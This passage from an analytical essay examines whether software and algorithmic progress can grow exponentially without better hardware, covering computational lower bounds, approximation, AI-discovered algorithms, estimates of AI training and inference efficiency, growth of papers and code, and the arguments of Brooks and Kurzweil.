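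For a forecast, the combined effect of new hardware and new software is more informative than the contest between them. New hardware alone raised the number of formulas solved by 27, new software alone by 41, and both together by 138. Twenty years of progress in software would therefore have helped less if hardware had not improved too. Part of the reason is that modern solvers suit modern machines. MapleSat19 was the best of all six solvers on the new computer but the worst of the three new ones on the old computer, and Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it strongly for recent hardware.

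### Lower bounds

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can solve a problem in fewer than a stated number of steps. Sorting has a simple one. Three names can be in any of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most 2 × 2 = 4 orders, and any method will sometimes need a third. In general, n names can be in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ of them. A method that always works therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is close to n log₂ n for large n.

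Sorting 1,000 names by comparing pairs takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never takes more than 8,977, so eighty years of further research could not have reduced the worst case by more than 5%.

The proof applies only to methods that sort by comparing items. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can count how many times each mark occurs and then write the marks out in order. This method, called counting sort, takes a number of steps proportional to n. For a million items, that is fewer steps than merge sort takes by a factor of at most about 20. No method can improve on linear growth here, because a program has to read every mark to sort them. Once a problem whose answer depends on the whole input has a linear-time method, performance engineering can reduce only the constant factor, and only so far.

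Many problems have reached this point. Rome and colleagues report that 39% of the families have a method that takes linear time or less, and that 64% have a method that matches a proven lower bound. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) puts the second figure at around half, though both papers cite the same survey. On either figure, premise 4 can't depend on better exact algorithms for the problems that programmers meet most often. For many of the remaining problems, nobody knows how far the best known method is from the true minimum.

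### Ways round a lower bound

A lower bound applies to an exactly stated task, and people can often accept a slightly different task. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists several ways to do this. A program can make random choices and accept a small chance of error, then repeat the calculation until an error is less likely than a hardware fault. It can use a method that is fast on typical inputs and slow only on rare ones, or exploit special features of the data, as counting sort does. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot can follow them without good vision.

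Approximation probably matters most. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. According to Li and colleagues, finding the shortest route through 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, even with analysis specific to that case. But *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, a difference that hardly matters to a delivery company.

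Li and colleagues collected 332 approximation algorithms for the 118 problems that Rome and colleagues had studied, and found significant gains for only about a fifth of the problems. Approximation raised the share of problems that can be solved in linear time from 35% to 43%. For between a quarter and a third of the NP-hard problems, a large group for which nobody knows a fast exact method, it cut the running time from exponential to polynomial, meaning a fixed power of n such as n² or n³. These gains are enormous, but 85 to 90% of the problems got no noticeable speed-up at any size or error the researchers tried, and hardly any got a moderate one. Approximation makes no sense for some problems, such as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, because the answer can only be yes or no.

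Neural networks are approximate too, and Li and colleagues argue that if so few textbook problems have good approximations, we shouldn't expect AI to find them everywhere. Their argument is stronger for guarantees than for everyday performance, because their survey covers methods with a proven limit on the error, and many useful programs have no such limit. In *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing*, Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues (2023) note that weather forecasts from neural networks apparently beat the best conventional models, but worry about accuracy when the inputs differ from the training data.

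A lower bound for ordinary computers need not apply to quantum computers. But Matsuoka and colleagues expect quantum computers to take over only a small part of today's work, because most quantum algorithms reduce n steps to about √n, and the machines would read data far more slowly than ordinary chips do. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that a proof by an AI system in November 2026 also rules out a class of very large quantum speed-ups on random data, though few experts had believed in them.

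All of these methods give up part of the original task, so strictly speaking they don't raise algorithmic efficiency, however useful they are.

### Algorithms found by AI

AI systems now discover new algorithms in addition to tuning existing code. In 2025, for example, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. The saving compounds for larger matrices because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4-by-4 arrangement of blocks, divide each block in the same way, and save multiplications at every level. For matrices with 4,096 rows, there are six levels. Strassen's method then needs about a fifth of the schoolbook multiplications, and AlphaEvolve's reduces Strassen's count by a further 12%. That reduction amounts to less than a fifth of a doubling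 in speed, and the extra additions and less orderly use of memory would offset some of the gain.

In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It runs in linear time and makes no random choices, a combination theorists had sought for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas came entirely from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra; the three researchers checked and simplified them.

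This is a major theoretical result, but it will hardly speed up anything in practice. The previous best method took n × α(n) steps, where α(n) grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network that could exist. The gain is therefore at most two doublings, and a larger constant factor could easily cancel it. A linear-time method that uses random choices already existed. Further improvements can only reduce the constant factor, because any algorithm that finds the cheapest links must read all their costs.

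Another 2026 result could matter more. AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a basic form of SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Methods therefore exist that are faster on large enough formulas than most theorists thought possible, but they may not be faster on formulas of practical size. A code-breaking algorithm that Anthropic announced a few days after the spanning tree algorithm is an extreme example of this gap between theory and practice. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that it would need a quantum computer with more quantum bits than there are atoms in the known universe, and that the code it breaks is not in wide use.

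Few of these discoveries would make a real program much faster. But they are a biased sample, because theorists choose open problems for their importance to theory, and the famous ones often have only a small gap left to close. AI may find larger gains in less famous places, such as the many techniques inside an integer programming solver. Sherry and Thompson's data end before any of this work, so their rates may understate what research with AI can achieve, although even faster research can't produce an algorithm that beats a lower bound.

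Some of the most celebrated AI results of 2026 prove limits on computation rather than speeding it up. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that two classes of problems, VP and VNP, are different. Both proofs concern the permanent of an n × n matrix, which is a sum of products of its entries. The determinant, a similar sum in which some of the products have minus signs, is easy to compute. The proofs show that for the permanent, the number of additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of n. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is far more than the proven minimum. Quanta Magazine describes the result as of interest mostly to complexity theorists.

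The proofs are a step towards the more important question of P versus NP, which was still open on 3 December 2026. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Most theorists think that the two classes differ. Aaronson put his confidence that they differ at 97%, lowered it to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it to 96% after the new proofs. If he is right, a proof would confirm that many important problems have no fast exact method that works in every case, but it would not make any program run faster. Resolving the question could bring a large speed-up only if the classes turned out to be equal, which is unlikely, and someone found a method with an exponent and constant factor small enough for practical use.

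## Getting more from each unit of AI training compute

Nobody has proved a useful lower bound on the compute needed to train an AI model to write good code, and AI training has become more efficient much faster than algorithms for most textbook problems have. According to most estimates published since 2024, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. But some of this gain appears only in large training runs, and AI companies achieved it while also buying far more computing power.

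### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

To measure algorithmic efficiency in AI, researchers choose a level of performance and track the least training compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this for image recognition. Their starting point was AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that named the objects in photographs far better than earlier programs. By 2019, researchers could train a network to the same accuracy with one forty-fourth of the operations. The rate of progress follows from that ratio and the two dates:

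- Annual factor: 44^(1/7) = 1.72, so efficiency rose 72% a year.
- Number of doublings: log₂ 44 = 5.46.
- Doubling time: 84 months / 5.46 = 15.4 months.

Hernandez and Brown give 16 months. Moore's law would have produced an 11-fold gain in the same seven years.

Their method only works if someone has trained a newer network to the old standard. Newer models usually use both better algorithms and more compute, so researchers have to fit an equation to separate the two effects. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) did this for image recognition in *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* and found that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

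Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. In pretraining, the first stage of training, these models learn to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. Their average prediction error is called the loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year, for a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023.

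An equation of this kind can credit algorithms with gains that came from compute, because the models with the best algorithms also tended to use the most compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al.) reports that correcting for this might reduce the estimate by a factor of about ten. Even then, efficiency would have roughly doubled every year.

### Recent estimates

Loss is a poor guide to whether a model can solve a physics problem, so newer studies use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The difficulty is that the best models soon answer nearly every question on a benchmark, often within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that

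score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models gave each model a capability number. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

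To separate compute from algorithms, they used a second equation:

C = k ln F + b

Here F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Estimating k requires a family of models that differ in size but share algorithms and data. The three suitable families available were all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each, and their average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Without better algorithms, the same rise in capability would have required e^(0.297/0.168) = 5.9 times as much compute each year, so algorithmic efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

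The estimate depends heavily on k. If extra compute helps less, algorithms must account for more of the improvement. The Llama 2 models alone imply fourfold progress a year, and the Llama 3.1 models imply twentyfold. The full range is from a factor of 1, which would mean no progress, to a factor of 50.

Taken at face value, the central estimate supports premise 4. With training compute held constant, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half its recent pace. Ho, Denain and colleagues also relate capability to the length of software task a model can complete. By their formula, that length would triple every year, compared with a 7.6-fold annual rise at the recent pace. This assumes that an algorithm helps small and large training runs equally, which they did not have enough data to test.

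*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, gives a much higher figure. It estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each level on a benchmark index, it fits a trend to every model that set a new record for low training compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year in the median trend and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average.

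A critic objected that a few inefficient models drove the result. Meta and xAI had used so much compute on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 that almost any later model of similar ability would look like a breakthrough. When the author excluded those two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that they were not the main cause but still distrusted the method, with good reason, since the results for individual ability levels ranged from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall. The author's own forecast was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

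Matching existing models is also easier than surpassing them. Through distillation, developers can train a small model on a larger model's answers, and the larger model's training compute is not counted in the small model's total. They can also tune a new model for the tests or let it use more computation when it answers. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, which is one reason to expect it to be lower.

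| Study | Performance held constant | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on images | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on text | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| MIRI | Level on a benchmark index | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 3 months |

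The increase in the figures down the table is weak evidence of acceleration because the studies measure different things. Only the later studies include what companies do to a model after pretraining.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all modern language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with its older equivalent. Most of the modern components each reduced the compute needed by less than half. Because the improvements overlapped, all the changes together, including the switch to the transformer itself, gave a 7.9-fold gain rather than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

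They then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that takes in text one word at a time. Some loss is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, called the excess loss, was proportional to C^(−0.093) for their transformers, where C is compute. To reach an excess loss of 3.4, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. By these figures, going from 3.4 to 2.5 multiplies the compute a transformer needs by about 27 and the compute an LSTM needs by about 100, so the transformer's advantage grows as training runs get larger.

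The second change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, they can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Influential advice from 2020 favoured large models too strongly. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. As with the first change, the gain was greater in larger training runs.

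Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to a typical training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Product | 3,360 | 11.7 | |

Two changes thus account for 88% of the doublings. The total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and better training data may explain some of the difference. For training runs of only 10¹⁶ operations, algorithms may have improved 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law.

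Scale-dependence also makes the measured rate depend on the baseline. Many recent transformers use a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each word. As training runs grow, such a model's advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold, a growth rate of zero. Both rates are correct, but the second is more relevant to a company that already uses transformers.

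The figure of 352 is less certain than the direction of the effect because it is extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, while leading models have many billions. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

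### If training compute stops growing

If training runs stopped growing, companies would keep the efficiency they already had, but the gains from old inventions would stop growing. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer gave about a 77-fold gain at the scale of 2017 training runs, and that gain would have stayed the same if training runs had stayed that size. Further progress would have needed new inventions, and the experiments suggest that most inventions since 2017 gave small gains.

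The loss may be modest for estimates that compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead uses the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations, the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain is 2.5-fold. Keeping compute at the 2025 level therefore removes about a quarter of that year's doublings from algorithms.

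Davidson thinks companies probably measure progress this way, and asks them to publish the results. But his reply partly reclassifies the loss. When last year's algorithms are the baseline, the growing benefit of older inventions counts as a benefit of compute, and it would still disappear if compute stopped growing. An accurate forecast has to include it once, under either compute or algorithms.

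Another objection is that the list of inventions is incomplete. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment in an online discussion of the work, points out that DeepMind's model Gopher used about a tenth of the compute of two other model families to reach the same score on a test of common sense. No invention described in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference. The comparison shows that unlisted sources can improve efficiency, but one test is not enough to measure by how much. The list also stops in mid-2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that this change was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though it made models much more expensive to run.

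The cost of reproducing an old model is a useful check on progress at a fixed scale. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat could train a model that matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, suggests how much different sources might have contributed to the gain.

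| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 2.6 |
| Better training data | 8 | 3.0 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 2.3 |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Product | 600 | 9.2 |

The hardware factor rests on a measured trend, but the others are guesses that fit the total. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Knowledge can therefore roughly double each year what a fixed, modest amount of compute achieves, although the estimates for leading models are higher. But even this gain relied on larger machines, because better data is the biggest factor, and nanochat's training text was selected with the help of ratings from Llama 3 70B, which took many thousands of times as much compute to train as GPT-2.

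The same blog post warns about counting a gain twice. Suppose a company buys chips that can calculate with shorter numbers, and its engineers find a way to train accurately with them. The company may record this as a gain in algorithms, even though its figures for computing power already include the chips' higher rated speed. Multiplying the two then exaggerates the growth of effective compute. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. The post's author, who has no experience of training language models, is unsure how much of that figure double counting explains.

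### Anthropic's figures from December 2026

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He also wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated the company's training compute.

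backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes training after pretraining. A reply to that post points out that it covers most of the models, so the most capable ones, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the fivefold yearly growth typical of leading models since 2020, a leading model in 2026 would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a twenty-fifth of that, which is less than five times GPT-4's compute, or fewer than 2.3 doublings. If algorithms improved sixfold a year over those three years, they contributed 7.8 doublings, so Kaplan's account is plausible.

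His article also explains why studies based on pretraining loss miss much of this progress. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This can greatly improve the model's answers without changing its pretraining loss. The table shows figures for OpenAI models from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article.

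| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss, yet o1 and o3 scored higher because of their additional training. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, sometimes a lot, so not all of this improvement came from better algorithms.

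Anthropic has not published the compute used for each model, and its experience may not be typical. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A small final training run can also follow many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The figures therefore show rapid growth without much larger training runs, but not necessarily without more computing power.

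### The falling price of a fixed capability

By most estimates, the cost of using AI has fallen even faster than the cost of training it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

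Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of this 13-fold yearly fall in cost. If the performance of AI chips per dollar grows 49% a year, it accounts for 0.6 of the 3.7 yearly halvings, leaving a fall of 13 / 1.49 = 8.7-fold a year. Both technology and business decisions contribute to the rest. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. One of their readers, Nils Lehr, adds that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing some of the fall in price.

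*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study that Gundlach also led, tries to remove these effects. It found that the price of a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. To reduce the influence of competition, it looked only at models that anyone can download and run, and then divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left a fall of about threefold a year, which the study attributes to algorithms.

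That remainder still includes distillation, and nobody has measured its share. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes that distillation explains most of it. Each better large model can be used to train a better small one, which is much cheaper to run. Running costs can also fall because a company trains a small model on far more text than would make the best use of training compute. Training then takes more compute for the same performance, so prices can fall even as training becomes less efficient.

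If distillation is the main cause, the price of a fixed capability depends on continued progress in the largest models. Small models could keep catching up for some time after the largest ones stopped improving, making existing capabilities cheaper. But copying a large model's answers cannot by itself take a small model far beyond the large one, so the next level of capability would still need a better large model or a new training method.

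## Whether programming knowledge itself grows exponentially

Whether programming knowledge grows exponentially, as premise 2 claims, depends on what one counts. The volume of scientific papers and program code has grown exponentially for decades, but volume is a poor guide to useful results. The amount of software one programmer can build in a given time grew far more slowly than hardware improved, at least until AI coding tools arrived. Where useful results have grown exponentially, research effort has usually had to grow exponentially too.

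### The volume of papers and code

In 1963 Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer in measuring the growth of science, observed that the number of scientific journals doubled every 10 to 15 years. According to Pendlebury in *Science's Go-Go Growth*, the pattern went back to the early 18th century, but Price knew it could not last and expected growth to follow an S-curve.

Modern estimates are of the same order. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, combined four databases and found that the number of publications had grown 4.1% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. The rate changed with events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. The rate for the physical and technical sciences, which include computer science, was nearly the same as for the life sciences. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, give a doubling time of 12 years. Even at that rate,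 the literature grows only 1.8-fold in a decade, while the number of transistors on a chip grows 32-fold under Moore's law.

Program code has grown much faster than the literature. Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019), in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, studied Software Heritage, an archive that held about four billion different files of public source code. They counted only files and commits (recorded sets of changes to a project) that had never appeared before. Since 1999, when the first popular site for sharing code opened, the number of new commits had doubled about every 30 months and the number of new files about every 22 months. Those rates are 32% and 46% a year, compared with 41% for Moore's law.

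More code doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. If it did, premise 2 would be true, and knowledge would grow at about the pace premise 4 needs. But a file counts as new if a programmer has changed a single character, so revising one file a hundred times adds a hundred to the total. The count also rises when more people take up programming, even if none of them discovers anything.

Another data set suggests that exponential growth may already have ended. *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (Dorner, Capraro and colleagues, 2020) examined 172,833 projects listed by Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source software. The monthly numbers of added lines of code, commits, contributors and new projects all grew exponentially at first, peaked in 2013 and then fell. The total amount of code still rises when monthly additions fall, but no longer exponentially.

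The two data sets conflict for 2013 to 2018. Dorner and colleagues themselves question whether Open Hub still represents open source as a whole. Software Heritage is probably the better guide, because it copies everything on GitHub, the most popular site for sharing code.

### Do useful results grow more slowly?

A measure of useful results should not rise just because people publish more. Milojević (2015), in *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, tried to build such a measure from the titles of 20 million articles in physics, astronomy and biomedicine. She split the titles into short phrases, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", and counted how many different phrases occurred in each batch of 10,000. Because every batch is the same size, a year with more papers doesn't automatically score higher. The range of ideas and the number of papers did not necessarily grow in the same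 periods. *Plea to publish less* (2022), an opinion paper, cites data in which the number of papers rises exponentially and the number of ideas only linearly.

These measurements show that counts of papers can mislead, but they are weak evidence of how fast knowledge actually grows. A batch of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones, so Milojević's measure could not grow exponentially for long even if knowledge did. Her study also did not cover computer science.

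Chollet (2012), an AI researcher, argues in *The Singularity is not coming* that science progresses roughly linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. The number of scientists had risen about tenfold in 50 years, their computers had improved even faster, and each discovery gave later researchers better tools. Yet physics, in his judgement, advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He sees a similar pattern in computer science, where computers had become a million times as fast since 1960, but most of the best algorithms dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and libraries of algorithms were only "a few times better".

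His explanation is that the first people in a field make the easy, important discoveries, and each later discovery takes more effort. To illustrate, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random importance and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, with 100 units of effort each, and chose the discoveries that gave them the greatest total importance. On average, the first researcher's discoveries had a total importance of 801, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concludes that exponentially growing resources only compensate for exponentially growing difficulty.

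The simulation is weaker support than it looks. Chollet describes the decline as exponential, but if each researcher had scored the same fraction of the previous one's total, the third would have scored about 120. The scores also decline because he made the supply of discoveries finite, and he acknowledges that with an unlimited supply, progress would be proportional to effort. New fields add to the supply. He argues that important new fields also get harder to find, but offers no data for this.

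The evidence from algorithms is mixed. Sherry and Thompson found that fewer families of algorithms improved in each decade after the 1970s, which supports Chollet. Bixby's tests of integer programming do not support his view, since better software alone sped up solving nearly 700,000-fold in 21 years.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring progress in different units. Suppose researchers make ten discoveries every year, and each one makes a program 5% faster. The total number of discoveries grows linearly, but the program's speed grows exponentially, by about 63% a year (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Speed is the measure that matters for premise 4, because users benefit from faster programs, however many discoveries produced them.

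### What one programmer can build

Brooks (1987) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that programmers' output would keep growing much more slowly than the power of hardware. He divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. The essential difficulty is working out exactly what a program should do and how its parts should fit together. The accidental difficulties are expressing that design in code and getting it to run. Programming languages such as Fortran, which spared programmers from writing machine instructions, had removed many accidental difficulties and raised productivity at least fivefold.

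Further gains from removing accidental difficulties have a limit, just as gains from adding processors do under Amdahl's law. If these difficulties take up a fraction a of a programmer's time, eliminating them completely makes the programmer at most 1/(1 − a) times as productive. A tenfold gain would therefore require at least nine-tenths of the work to be accidental. Brooks believed that most of the time already went into the essential part of the work, in which case eliminating all the accidental difficulties could not double productivity. He concluded that we should never expect "twofold gains every two years" in software.

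Brooks formally predicted only that no single invention would bring a tenfold improvement within ten years. He thought that many smaller ones together could. If they did so within a decade, productivity would double about every three years, which is slower than Moore's law but still exponential. Brooks reviewed the prediction in 1995 and judged it correct, according to Strategic Engineering's *The mythical silver bullet*.

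Programmers can escape part of this limit by reusing other people's work. A library written once can serve thousands of programs, and other programmers can build larger libraries on top of it. If every new layer halved the remaining work, productivity would double with each layer. Brooks himself made the similar point that using n copies of a program effectively multiplies its developers' productivity by n. He called the growth of a mass market for software the most important long-run trend in the field.

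He attributes much of that trend to cheaper hardware. In 1960 a company that had paid $2 million for a computer could justify spending another $250,000 on a custom payroll program. By the 1980s a computer cost $50,000 and a custom program would have cost several times as much, so companies changed their payroll procedures to suit a standard package. Cheaper computers also created many more customers for each program. If computers stop getting cheaper, this source of productivity will probably grow more slowly.

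Reuse also saves effort only on problems that someone has already solved. One study that Rousseau and colleagues cite examined more than four million projects on GitHub and found that exact copies of files made up almost 70% of the code. The total amount of code was therefore roughly three times the amount of original code, which is less than two doublings. This figure understates reuse because it leaves out libraries that programs use without copying, but it is far from a doubling every two years.

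AI coding tools are a more serious challenge to Brooks, although the first careful evidence supported him. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with open-source developers, randomly choosing which tasks they could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

By the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic were adding eight times as much code per person to the company's software as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much their total output had increased, assuming that coding had taken half of their time and that they had become no faster at anything else. In the simplest model, a standard one in economics, output is then proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so it would have risen by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

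Brooks's argument corresponds to a stricter model, in which every unit of research needs fixed amounts of code and other work. Even infinitely fast coding could then only double output, and researchers would have no use for more than twice as much code. Kwa takes the eightfold increase as evidence against that model. But that depends on the extra code being useful, and he describes colleagues who use AI to write things they would never have bothered to write by hand. AI code can also be longer than human code that does the same job. In the 2025 trial it was between 1.2 and 2.6 times as long, and correcting for this lowers his estimate to about 2.

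Kwa's best guess is 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In surveys about their own gains, a broad group of engineers and researchers estimated about 2 and people at Anthropic estimated 4, but the 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust such answers.

Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Under the square-root model, output per researcher was doubling about every seven months. Three quarters are too few to establish an exponential trend, and training the models that wrote the code took enormous amounts of computing power. Still, by Brooks's argument, the gain would have been smaller if most of the work was essential and AI helped only with the rest.

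### Kurzweil's equations

None of these measurements explains why knowledge should grow exponentially at all. Ray Kurzweil offered an explanation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote V for the computing power that a unit of money buys and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and connected them with two equations:

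V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. In the second, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because better computers help engineers to learn more. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and the solution is

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

Knowledge and computing power therefore both double every ln 2/(c₁c₂) years. If c₁c₂ is 0.35, they double every two years.

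Kurzweil then added the resources that society spends on computing, which also grow exponentially. In this version, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to resources times computing power, which produces a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. As evidence, he cited that computing power doubled every three years in the early 20th century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005. The acceleration has not continued. The performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled only about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

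Even plain exponential growth requires a to be exactly 1 in dW/dt = kWᵃ, a more general version of the combined equation. Kurzweil's first model assumes this value. If a is 2, knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil derives this result and rejects it because matter and energy appear to be finite. If a is ½, W = (√W₀ + kt/2)², so knowledge eventually grows only as the square of time. The appendix does not consider values below 1. Its main evidence for exponential growth is the historical growth of computing, which is what the model is supposed to explain.

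Kurzweil's equations are also a poor basis for premise 4. His W is knowledge of how to build computers, but even if it included programming, it would stop growing exponentially once computing power, V, stopped growing. With V fixed, the second equation makes knowledge grow by the same amount every year. If W had been doubling every two years, it would be 4.5 times as large after a decade of constant computing power, compared with 32 times if V had kept growing. In this model, knowledge grows exponentially only because hardware improves, so it cannot replace hardware improvement.

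### The ideas production function

Economists use a more flexible equation, in which knowledge comes from people doing research. In the ideas production function, A is the existing stock of knowledge and E is research effort, such as the number of researchers:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × E^λ

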